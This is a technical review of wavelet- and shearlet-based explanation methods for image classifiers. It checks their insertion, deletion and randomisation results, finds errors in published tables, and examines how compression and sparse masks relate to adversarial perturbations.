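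The smooth pixel mask's score depends heavily on how much of the image it must keep. A mask that keeps 20% of an evenly bright image retains about 20% of the pixel sum, so its CP-$\ell_1$ Pixel score cannot exceed about 5 unless masking raises the class probability. At 5% of the area, the limit is about 20. Kolek and colleagues repeated the comparison at 5% and 10%, and with MobileNetV3-Small as the classifier, and ShearletX still scored higher. However, they used the same area for every photograph in each run. Choosing the smallest sufficient area for each image, as Fong and colleagues had done, would have made the comparison harder for ShearletX.

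### Insertion and deletion

Importance scores need a test that uses the whole ranking. The usual tests are insertion and deletion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the parts in order of importance. Deletion starts from the full image and removes them in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, so a good ranking has an insertion score near 1 and a deletion score near 0. For example, if the probability after each of four equal steps is 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is their average, 0.7.

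Kolek and colleagues used these tests to compare ShearletX with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop on 50 random ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. They first added and removed shearlet coefficients for ShearletX and pixels for the other methods, setting missing values to zero. ShearletX did best on the first part of the insertion curves, where the probability rose quickly, but the probability then collapsed.

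The collapse occurred because ShearletX sets most mask weights to zero and does not rank the coefficients those weights apply to. After adding the selected coefficients, the test therefore adds the rest in arbitrary order. A partial, unordered set of shearlets can distort the image, even though every coefficient comes from the original photograph. The deletion curves also started well, falling rapidly, but then flattened.

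In a second version, Kolek and colleagues ranked pixels by their magnitude in the ShearletX explanation, so that every method added and removed pixels. They replaced deleted pixels with blurred values and lowered both penalties to 0.5 so that fewer pixels would be zero and therefore unranked. ShearletX had the best insertion curves for two of the three classifiers. Its deletion curves were competitive with those of the other methods but no better.

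Ranking by magnitude is crude because a bright pixel can outrank a dark one that matters more, so the good insertion result is somewhat surprising. However, the test used lower penalties, which give fuller explanations than the recommended settings do, and 50 photographs is a small sample.

### WAM's large lead

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. They define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. These are the results for EfficientNet, a convolutional network:

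| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, path-integrated | 0.419 | 0.049 | 0.370 | 0.165 |
| WAM, smoothed | 0.447 | 0.097 | 0.350 | 0.213 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 | 0.149 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.180 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.211 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.234 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 | 0.219 |

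WAM's faithfulness is about six times that of Grad-CAM. On all four networks, WAM's smoothed variant had the best insertion score and its path-integrated variant had the best deletion score. But the smoothed variant's deletion score on ResNet was 0.119, worse than SmoothGrad's 0.083.

The last column gives a very different picture. To compute μ-fidelity, an experimenter chooses many random sets $u$ of a fixed size, sets their features to zero, and compares the total importance of each set with the resulting drop in probability:

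$$\mu\text{-fidelity} = \mathrm{Corr}_u\Big(\sum_{i \in u} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_u=0]})\Big),$$

where $g_i$ is the score of feature $i$. If removing sets with higher total scores always does proportionally more damage, the correlation is 1.

Integrated Gradients had the highest average μ-fidelity over the four networks, at 0.228. WAM's smoothed variant was fourth of the eight methods with 0.213, and its path-integrated variant was seventh with 0.171. The three methods with the best μ-fidelity, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, had the worst faithfulness, so the two tests evidently do not measure the same quality. All the μ-fidelity correlations are low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance.

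Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score should give the printed faithfulness score, and this check reveals several errors. In the paper's main table, the insertion scores of the two WAM variants on EfficientNet are swapped. The table lists 0.447 for the path-integrated variant, but subtracting its deletion score of 0.049 gives 0.398, not the printed 0.370. The detailed table lists 0.419, which does give 0.370.

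The ResNet comparison with newer methods swaps the two variants' scores. It lists a faithfulness of 0.438 for the path-integrated variant and 0.344 for the smoothed one, the reverse of the detailed table. The separate test of different wavelets supports the detailed table, since both list insertion and deletion scores of 0.422 and 0.078 for the path-integrated variant. The newer comparison also lists 0.344 as an insertion score, apparently copied from the faithfulness column, and an impossible correlation of 1.151 for a competing method.

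These slips don't change WAM's lead over the pixel methods, but they affect the choice between its variants. Kasmi and colleagues use the EfficientNet results to say that path integration outperforms smoothing. But averaged over the four networks, smoothing scores higher on faithfulness, 0.386 against 0.373.

The identical scores for Haar, Daubechies and CDF wavelets are harder to dismiss as a slip. Kasmi and colleagues say the scores match because every wavelet rebuilds the same image. But that is true only when all the coefficients are present, and the insertion and deletion tests mostly use partial sets. For sound, the insertion scores ranged from 0.438 to 0.446 across wavelets. Only inspecting the code could show whether the image tests used the same wavelet each time.

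### Five per cent of what?

The more serious problem is that these tests compare different kinds of change. In a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, 5% is 3,277 pixels, or a patch of about 57 by 57. The same number of wavelet coefficients can include all 1,024 of the coarsest, which together make a complete thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, and another 2,253 for edges. Adding 5% of the coefficients can therefore give the classifier a blurred version of the whole scene, whereas 5% of the pixels gives it a fragment or a scatter of dots.

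Deleting wavelet coefficients differs just as much from deleting pixels. With five scales, the 64 approximation coefficients are only 0.1% of the total, but setting them to zero removes the average brightness of every block in the picture, while removing 0.1% of the pixels leaves 66 black dots.

On EfficientNet, the path-integrated variant of WAM improves on Grad-CAM by 0.055 on insertion and 0.254 on deletion. Part of the reason may be that Grad-CAM ranks a compact region highest, so deleting that region first leaves the rest of the photograph intact, and some evidence for the class may survive. Compared with Integrated Gradients, the gains are 0.306 on insertion and only 0.064 on deletion. Integrated Gradients on pixels tends to give a scattered ranking. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly makes a photograph hard to recognise, which produces a good deletion score, but scattered pixels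 on a black background are also hard to recognise, which produces a poor insertion score.

The faithfulness score makes this worse. Deleting parts from most to least important produces the same images, in reverse order, as inserting them from least to most important. A ranking's deletion score is therefore the insertion score of the reversed ranking, and faithfulness measures how much better a ranking does than its reverse. With pixels in a scattered order, the partial images are scattered dots in both directions. With wavelet coefficients ranked by size, one direction starts with a recognisable blur and the other with faint fine detail. Ranking by size would probably score well on faithfulness for any competent classifier, even though the ranking contains no information about the classifier.

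WAM's path-integrated scores multiply each average gradient by the size of the coefficient, so they partly resemble a ranking by coefficient size. Kasmi and colleagues report no results for such a ranking, and they compare WAM with pixel methods rather than with CartoonX or ShearletX. The faithfulness of 0.370 therefore shows that WAM finds coefficients that are enough for a decision, but it doesn't show how much WAM's gradients contribute beyond ordinary compression.

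However, results on other data suggest that the wavelet basis does not guarantee a high score. On a set of 298 three-dimensional medical scans, with a ResNet adapted to 3D and two wavelet scales, the two WAM variants had faithfulness scores of −0.279 and −0.224, while SmoothGrad scored 0.115. A negative score means that the reversed ranking would have done better. With another network, both variants did better than their competitors on the same scans. On one of the two sound collections, WAM scored about −0.08 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.151.

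The random baseline for CartoonX addresses only unselective choices. Kolek and colleagues tried harder to make the representations comparable with their CP scores, which divide each explanation's information by that of the full image in the same representation. They say this accounts for the greater sparsity of wavelets and shearlets. The division does correct for differences in total information, but the correction depends on how the coefficients are scaled, and half of the total in pixels does not necessarily carry the same evidence as half of the total in shearlets.

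The second set of ShearletX curves is the best remedy so far, because every method in it adds and removes pixels. But because this test treats each pixel as a single unit, it doesn't measure how well ShearletX separates patterns that cross at one pixel, such as the harp string and the sleeve.

A fairer comparison would rank the same coefficients by WAM's scores, by a CartoonX mask and by size, using the same wavelet and replacement values each time. To compare different representations, one could plot the class probability against the squared difference between the altered and original images instead of the number of parts changed. A change to a few coarse coefficients would then not count as small just because there are few of them. This measure would not show whether the altered images resemble anything the classifier saw in training.

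### Randomising the weights

A method could do well on insertion and deletion just by finding prominent structures in the photograph. Kasmi and colleagues therefore also used a test from Adebayo and colleagues (2018) to check whether WAM depends on what the network has learned. They reset the trained weights of a ResNet-18 to initial values, one layer after another, and correlated each new explanation with the original. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the correlation fell significantly as they reset more layers, so WAM passes this basic test.

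The test is easier to pass because of the order in which it goes through the layers. Kasmi and colleagues describe the usual procedure as starting at the layer next to the output, but they started at the first layer, next to the image. Every later layer then receives signals unlike those it was trained on, so the first step alone may badly disrupt the classifier. Starting at the output would show more precisely which layers the explanation depends on.

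The correlation fell less for the path-integrated variant than for the smoothed one. Kasmi and colleagues attribute this to the preference of untrained networks for coarse scales. The multiplication by coefficient size offers another explanation. Take coefficients 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, with these average gradients:

| | Gradients | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 20, 18, 1, 2 |
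| Randomised network | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 30, 12, 4, 0.5 |

The two networks rank the gradients in opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1, but the scores have a rank correlation of 0.8 because both sets of gradients are multiplied by the same coefficients. To separate the two explanations, one could correlate the average gradients before this multiplication. If the path-integrated variant then lost its correlation as quickly as the smoothed one, the photograph would account for the difference.

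The ShearletX paper, like the CartoonX paper, reports no test of this kind.

### Running time

The published times are all for MobileNetV3-Small, but they come from two papers. Kolek and colleagues timed CartoonX on an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card but do not name the hardware they used for ShearletX, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Method | CartoonX paper | ShearletX paper |
|---|---|---|
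| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 s | 0.31 s |
| Grad-CAM | | 0.13 s |
| LIME | | 5.22 s |
| WaveletX | | 7.99 s |
| Smooth pixel mask | | 11.61 s |
| Pixel RDE | 34.09 s | |
| CartoonX | 45.10 s | |
| ShearletX | | 54.26 s |

The time given for CartoonX is for 16 noise samples per step, but the main experiments used 64. If the time grows in proportion to the number of samples, one explanation at those settings takes about three minutes. WaveletX is much faster mainly because it takes 300 steps instead of 2,000. The two methods take similar time per run of the classifier, about 1.4 milliseconds for CartoonX and 1.7 for WaveletX.

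By these figures, ShearletX is nearly seven times slower than WaveletX, not roughly five times slower, as Kolek and colleagues state. They suggest a less redundant shearlet system, which would shrink the mask.

Both papers also propose training a second network to supply a good starting mask, so that the search needs fewer steps. Dubbeldam and colleagues tried simpler rules for choosing the starting mask in CartoonX, but these did not reduce the running time.

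## What wavelet explanations reveal about adversarial examples

Adversarial examples let us check an explanation of a network's mistake, because we know what caused the mistake. The network labelled the original photograph correctly, and the only change is a faint pattern, called the adversarial perturbation, that an attacker added to the pixels. When a network labels an unaltered photograph of a dog on a leopard-print chair "Egyptian cat", nobody knows for certain what caused the mistake, so we can't check whether the explanation is right.

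An explanation of an adversarial image could isolate the perturbation, show real parts of the photograph that happen to resemble the wrong class, or show nothing a person can make sense of. No published study seems to have computed wavelet, shearlet or JPEG2000-based explanations for adversarial images, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from the sizes of the coefficients involved.

### How large the perturbation is

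Many experiments let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose every pixel of a 256 by 256 grey image goes up or down by this amount, with signs that look random. An orthonormal wavelet transform preserves the sum of squares, so a typical coefficient at every scale also changes by about 0.03.

By comparison, a sharp vertical edge between two areas whose brightness differs by 0.5 can produce larger coefficients at coarser scales. In the orthonormal Haar transform, a block that the edge crosses from top to bottom has a horizontal detail coefficient of 0.5 times the distance, in pixels, from the edge to the nearer side of the block. At the finest scale that distance can only be 1, so the coefficient is 0.5. At the fifth scale the distance can be as much as 16, so the coefficient can reach 8.

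| Scale | Block width in pixels | Edge, at most | Random-looking perturbation, typically | Perturbation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The squares of all 65,536 pixel changes add up to about 64.5. A single coefficient of 8 from a strong edge has a square of 64, so it has about as much energy as the entire perturbation.

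Compression by size therefore drops a random-looking perturbation first, but not all of it, because each coefficient it keeps still includes its share of the change. If an encoder keeps the 4,096 largest coefficients, a sixteenth of the total, about a sixteenth of the perturbation's energy remains. The perturbation's typical size in the pixels falls from 8 brightness levels to 2.

The last column shows how an attacker could get around this. A perturbation that brightens the left half of a 32-pixel block and darkens the right half puts all its energy into one coefficient of 1.0, which compression may well keep.

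### Compression as a clean-up step

If compression removes most of the perturbation, a classifier that receives a compressed image should be harder to fool. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) gives a theoretical argument for this. It builds on an earlier conjecture that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. As a defense, it proposes a first stage that passes only a sparse version of the input to the rest of the network.

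A linear score shows how much this could help. If each of the 65,536 pixels has a weight of 1/256 or −1/256, random noise of 8 levels out of 255, or 0.0314, typically shifts the score by only 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight shifts it by $65{,}536 \times 0.0314 / 256 \approx 8$. If the score depends equally on all 65,536 wavelet coefficients and only 4,096 are kept, the same attack shifts it by a sixteenth as much, or 0.5. An attacker who knows which coefficients will be kept can target those and shift it by up to 2.

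*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) tested the idea on the Inception v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It used an attack that takes one step along the gradient and a stronger one that takes many small steps. It set the compression strength in decibels, at four settings that correspond to typical errors of about 7, 10, 14 and 18 brightness levels. The table gives the network's accuracy after JPEG2000 compression.

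| Attack and largest change per pixel | No compression | Error 7 | Error 10 | Error 14 | Error 18 | Smallest file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 5 levels | 22.1% | 37.8% | 49.0% | 57.7% | 51.3% | 63.4% |
| One step, 10 levels | 24.4% | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| One step, 20 levels | 26.6% | 28.1% | 28.3% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 42.8% |
| Many steps, 15 levels | 1.6% | 4.5% | 16.4% | 42.9% | 46.1% | 51.1% |

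Accuracy against the attack with many steps stays low until the permitted error approaches the size of the perturbation, and then rises steeply. This fits the arithmetic, since an encoder allowed a typical error of only 7 levels cannot remove a perturbation of 20, because removing it would be an error of 20. Aydemir and colleagues similarly suggest that milder compression tends to preserve the adversarial noise along with the image.

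It is less clear whether wavelets do this better than ordinary JPEG. At the smallest file size, accuracy is higher with JPEG2000 against all four attacks, at 51.1% compared with 22.9% for the attack with many steps. But the JPEG2000 files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 KB, so JPEG2000 was compressing the images roughly twice as much. At equal error, JPEG2000 has the higher accuracy in nine of the sixteen comparisons, JPEG in six, and one is a tie. Aydemir and colleagues write that JPEG does better at equal error, but their own figures do not support this. Many of the differences are only one or two percentage points, which is small for a test on 1,000 photographs.

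They also report no accuracy for clean photographs after the same compression, so we do not know how much the compression reduces it. Shaham and seven co-authors (2018) considered this loss when they compared several ways of simplifying an image, including JPEG, a low-resolution wavelet approximation and soft-thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount. JPEG tended to do best. Soft-thresholding did well in specific cases and reduced accuracy on unaltered images less.

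The weaker result for the low-resolution approximation makes sense. It drops all the coefficients at the finest scales, including the edge coefficients of 0.5 that choosing by size would keep.

### What a sparse mask would keep

A mask explanation has the opposite task, because it has to preserve the wrong label. It may be able to do this with fewer wavelet coefficients than it would need to keep the perturbation that compression discards.

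Suppose a classifier chooses between "dog" and "cat", and the probability of "cat" is $\sigma(t)$, where $t$ is the sum of the contributions of the wavelet coefficients. The dog's outline contributes −6, and a pattern on the chair contributes 1.5. Without an attack, $t = -4.5$ and the probability of "cat" is 0.01. An attacker then changes a thousand other coefficients slightly, and each change adds 0.007 to $t$. This raises $t$ to 2.5 and the probability to 0.924.

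We can now run CartoonX with zeros as replacement values and a penalty of 0.0006 per coefficient, equivalent to $\lambda k = 40$ for an image of this size.

| Coefficients kept | $t$ | Probability of "cat" | Distortion plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,002 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.601 |
| The perturbation's 1,000 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.606 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| The chair pattern | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.012 |

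The mask strongly favors the chair pattern, so the finished picture would make it look as if the network mistook the chair for a cat. But the network had labelled the same chair and dog correctly before the attack. The mask preserves the wrong label by removing the evidence for the right one, which makes the perturbation unnecessary.

If the chair had no pattern, the attacked image would have $t = 1$ and a "cat" probability of 0.73. The best mask would then be nearly empty, with a total weight of about 33 spread over the perturbation's thousand coefficients. The masked image would have a "cat" probability of only 0.56.

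Even if a mask isolated the perturbation perfectly, the perturbation would be hard to see in the CartoonX image. A finest-scale Haar coefficient of 0.03 changes the pixels by about 4 brightness levels, and CartoonX would show that difference against black. To find the perturbation, a reader would have to look at the mask weights or brighten the image considerably.

Real networks do not simply add up contributions, and a perturbation designed for one photograph may stop working when the mask removes the rest of that photograph. The example still shows why a readable explanation of an adversarial image would prove little.

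A simple check would be to apply the mask found on the attacked image to the coefficients of the original photograph. If the classifier still gives the wrong label, the mask did not depend on the perturbation. In the example, the mask that keeps only the chair pattern gives 0.818 for both images, so it explains nothing about the attack.

### The closest existing tests

In the first version of the CartoonX paper, from October 2021, Kolek and colleagues write that they are pursuing applications such as detecting adversarial examples, but they report no experiment on this.

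*Scale Matters* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the WCAM paper, applies the method to "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassifies. Because these photographs contain no adversarial perturbation, they cannot show how WCAM would explain an attacked image.

The same paper's maps of damaged photographs are more relevant. When blur or pixelation changed the network's answer, the important regions usually stayed on the object, but the important scales changed. In a pixelated picture of a turtle that the network labelled "electric ray", details about one pixel in size had become more important. If adversarial perturbations act the same way, a wavelet map might show an effect that an ordinary heat map would miss. However, Kasmi and colleagues show this shift in scale only through examples, and blur and pixelation are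 not designed to mislead a particular network.

The best precedent uses pixels rather than wavelets. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi attacked photographs with changes of up to 8 brightness levels and computed deletion masks for the labels that the network then gave. The masks looked abnormal compared with those for clean photographs. Fong and Vedaldi trained a second network to detect adversarial images from their masks, and it was 93.6% accurate. It was much less accurate with the results of other saliency methods.

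They also used the masks to try to undo the attack. Across 5,000 images, removing the masked region restored the network's label for the clean photograph in 40.64% of cases and the true label in 37.32%.

The detection result is impressive, but it shows only that the masks contain evidence of the attack and doesn't explain it. The recovered labels are harder to interpret because blurring a region removes the fine detail of any perturbation there, so blurring a random region of the same size might also restore some labels. These were also deletion masks, so the 93.6% may not carry over to CartoonX and ShearletX, which look for a set that preserves the label.

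### Fine detail or coarse patterns?

Whether a wavelet explanation could isolate an adversarial perturbation depends on the scales at which the perturbation affects the classifier. Aydemir and colleagues conclude from their results that compression helps against attacks mainly because it suppresses high frequencies, which correspond to fine scales. This would mean that the attack is mostly fine detail.

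A 2022 experiment suggests instead that adversarial attacks depend more on low frequencies than on high ones. Researchers attacked ten networks trained on ImageNet, once with a method that uses gradients and once with a method that uses only the network's outputs, and collected 437 successful images from each. The gradient method's perturbations were mostly low-frequency, while the other method's contained all frequencies about equally. The researchers removed one band of frequencies at a time from the attacked images. Removing a low band reduced the probability of the attacker's chosen class more than removing a high one.

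That last result is weaker than it looks, because removing low frequencies also did the most damage to the correct label of the clean photographs, so it may destroy evidence for any class. A better test would filter only the perturbation, then add either its coarse or its fine part to the untouched photograph.

Part of the disagreement is about what "low-frequency" means. The images in the 2022 experiment were 224 pixels wide, so the highest frequency along a row was 112 cycles. A pattern that repeats every six pixels has about 37 cycles, so it falls in the lower half of that range. In a wavelet transform, the same pattern belongs to the second-finest scale. Strong JPEG2000 compression removes most coefficients at that scale unless they lie on an edge, so an attack can be "low-frequency" and still be removed by compression. Aydemir and colleagues' multi-step attack was of the same type as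 the 2022 gradient method, and compression raised accuracy against it from 1.6% to 51.1%.

The result also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. A photograph has much less energy at fine scales than at coarse ones, so a perturbation that changes every coefficient by 0.03 changes the fine-scale content most in proportion. Image size may also matter, since an earlier finding that the noise is mostly high-frequency came from the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

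WAM could help to settle this. Its path-integrated scores normally start from a black image, but they could start from the original photograph instead:

$$\gamma_i = (z_i^{\text{adv}} - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f\circ\mathcal{W}^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\big(z + \alpha(z^{\text{adv}} - z)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $z$ holds the coefficients of the original image, $z^{\text{adv}}$ those of the attacked image, and $f$ is the score of the wrong class. The first factor is then the perturbation's own coefficient. By completeness, the attribution scores add up to the full rise in $f$. If $f$ rose by 8 and the attribution scores for the three finest scales totaled 2, 5 and 1, the second-finest scale would account for most of the rise. The attribution scores would also show where in the image the attack acted.

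### Scale profiles of hardened networks

The published evidence from WAM and WCAM is about networks rather than attacks. Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network more robust to attacks, includes adversarial images in training. Kasmi and colleagues computed path-integrated WAM scores on ImageNet photographs for a standard ResNet and three adversarially trained ones, then averaged each scale's share of importance over 1,000 explanations. The standard network relied more on fine scales than the other three did.

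Each profile partly reflects the sizes of the photograph's coefficients. These are the same for every network, so the difference between the profiles must come from the gradients.

*Scale Matters* gives figures for a similar comparison with WCAM on 100 photographs. "Robust training" refers to three methods that train on distorted or restyled pictures but not on adversarial examples.

| Scale | Standard training | Robust training | Adversarial training |
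|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 pixels | 0.837 | 0.895 | 0.954 |
| 4 to 8 pixels | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| 2 to 4 pixels | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 1 to 2 pixels | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The 0.064 that the paper lists as the "standard error" of the first figure is probably the standard deviation. It cannot be the standard error, because with 100 photographs that would imply a standard deviation of 0.64, and shares between 0 and 1 that average 0.837 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.37. If 0.064 is the standard deviation, the standard error is about 0.006. The difference between 0.837 and 0.954, which would be unconvincing if the label were right, is then far too large to be chance.

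Both methods show that adversarial training shifts a network's attention towards coarse scales, as earlier work with Fourier frequencies also found. These results don't establish Kasmi and colleagues' further claim that WAM can be used to evaluate a network's robustness. Putting a strong blur in front of any network would give it an extremely coarse profile, yet an attacker could still use coarse patterns, whose coefficients can reach 1.0 at the fifth scale. The networks in the middle column also have coarser profiles than the standard one, although nobody trained them against attacks. A coarse profile is a common side effect of hardening, and measuring robustness still requires attacking the network.

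The profiles also describe ordinary photographs. They do not show which scales a network relies on when an attack succeeds.

### Can anyone trust an explanation of an attacked image?

A mask search works much like an adversarial attack, so on an adversarial image it may exploit the same weaknesses in the network that the attacker did.

Kolek and colleagues looked for a mask on a photograph of a smooth blue sky that would make the network respond as it did to a photograph of an airplane. Pixel RDE drew an artificial airplane in the sky, but CartoonX did not. The sparsity penalty is unlikely to be the reason. They multiplied the distortion by a million and set the penalty to 80,000, presumably for a mask that keeps everything, so that penalty would have been less than 6% of the largest possible weighted distortion.

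The smooth sky protected CartoonX because it had almost no fine-scale coefficients, but an attack would add coefficients of about 0.03 everywhere. A mask could then keep those that favour some class and drop the others. The resulting lines would be too faint for people to notice, but the attack shows that networks respond to changes of that size. Kolek and colleagues tried only a clean sky, so how much of the protection would remain under attack is unknown.

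The replacement values add another uncertainty. Kolek and colleagues mention inpainting as a way to avoid unrealistic altered images, but in an adversarial image it would replace the perturbation with clean texture. The wrong label might then disappear for reasons that have little to do with which parts the mask kept.

The size of an explanation might be more useful than its picture for detecting adversarial examples. Kolek and colleagues describe an RDE mask as defining a set of altered images on which the network behaves nearly the same way. If a label depends on thousands of tiny, coordinated changes, this set should be small, because replacing many coefficients breaks the coordination. If most photographs keep their label with 2% of their coefficients and one needs 25%, that photograph may be adversarial.

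Kasmi and colleagues tried something similar for ordinary damage such as blur. They compared how many top-ranked coefficients the network needed for the right label with the share of damaged versions of the same photograph it still recognised. They report a relationship but concede that they haven't yet found a convincing metric. The chair example shows how the warning could fail for attacks, because one real pattern was enough to preserve the wrong label.

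An attacker who expects an inspection could also design the perturbation so that the explanation looks harmless. This is probably easier against WAM, which needs only a gradient, than against a mask search that takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

Someone who receives a suspicious image usually does not have the original to apply the mask to, but they could use a strongly compressed copy of the suspicious image instead. If the mask preserves the label on the suspicious image but not on the copy, the explanation depends on small coefficients that compression removed, so the visible edges do not fully explain the label.
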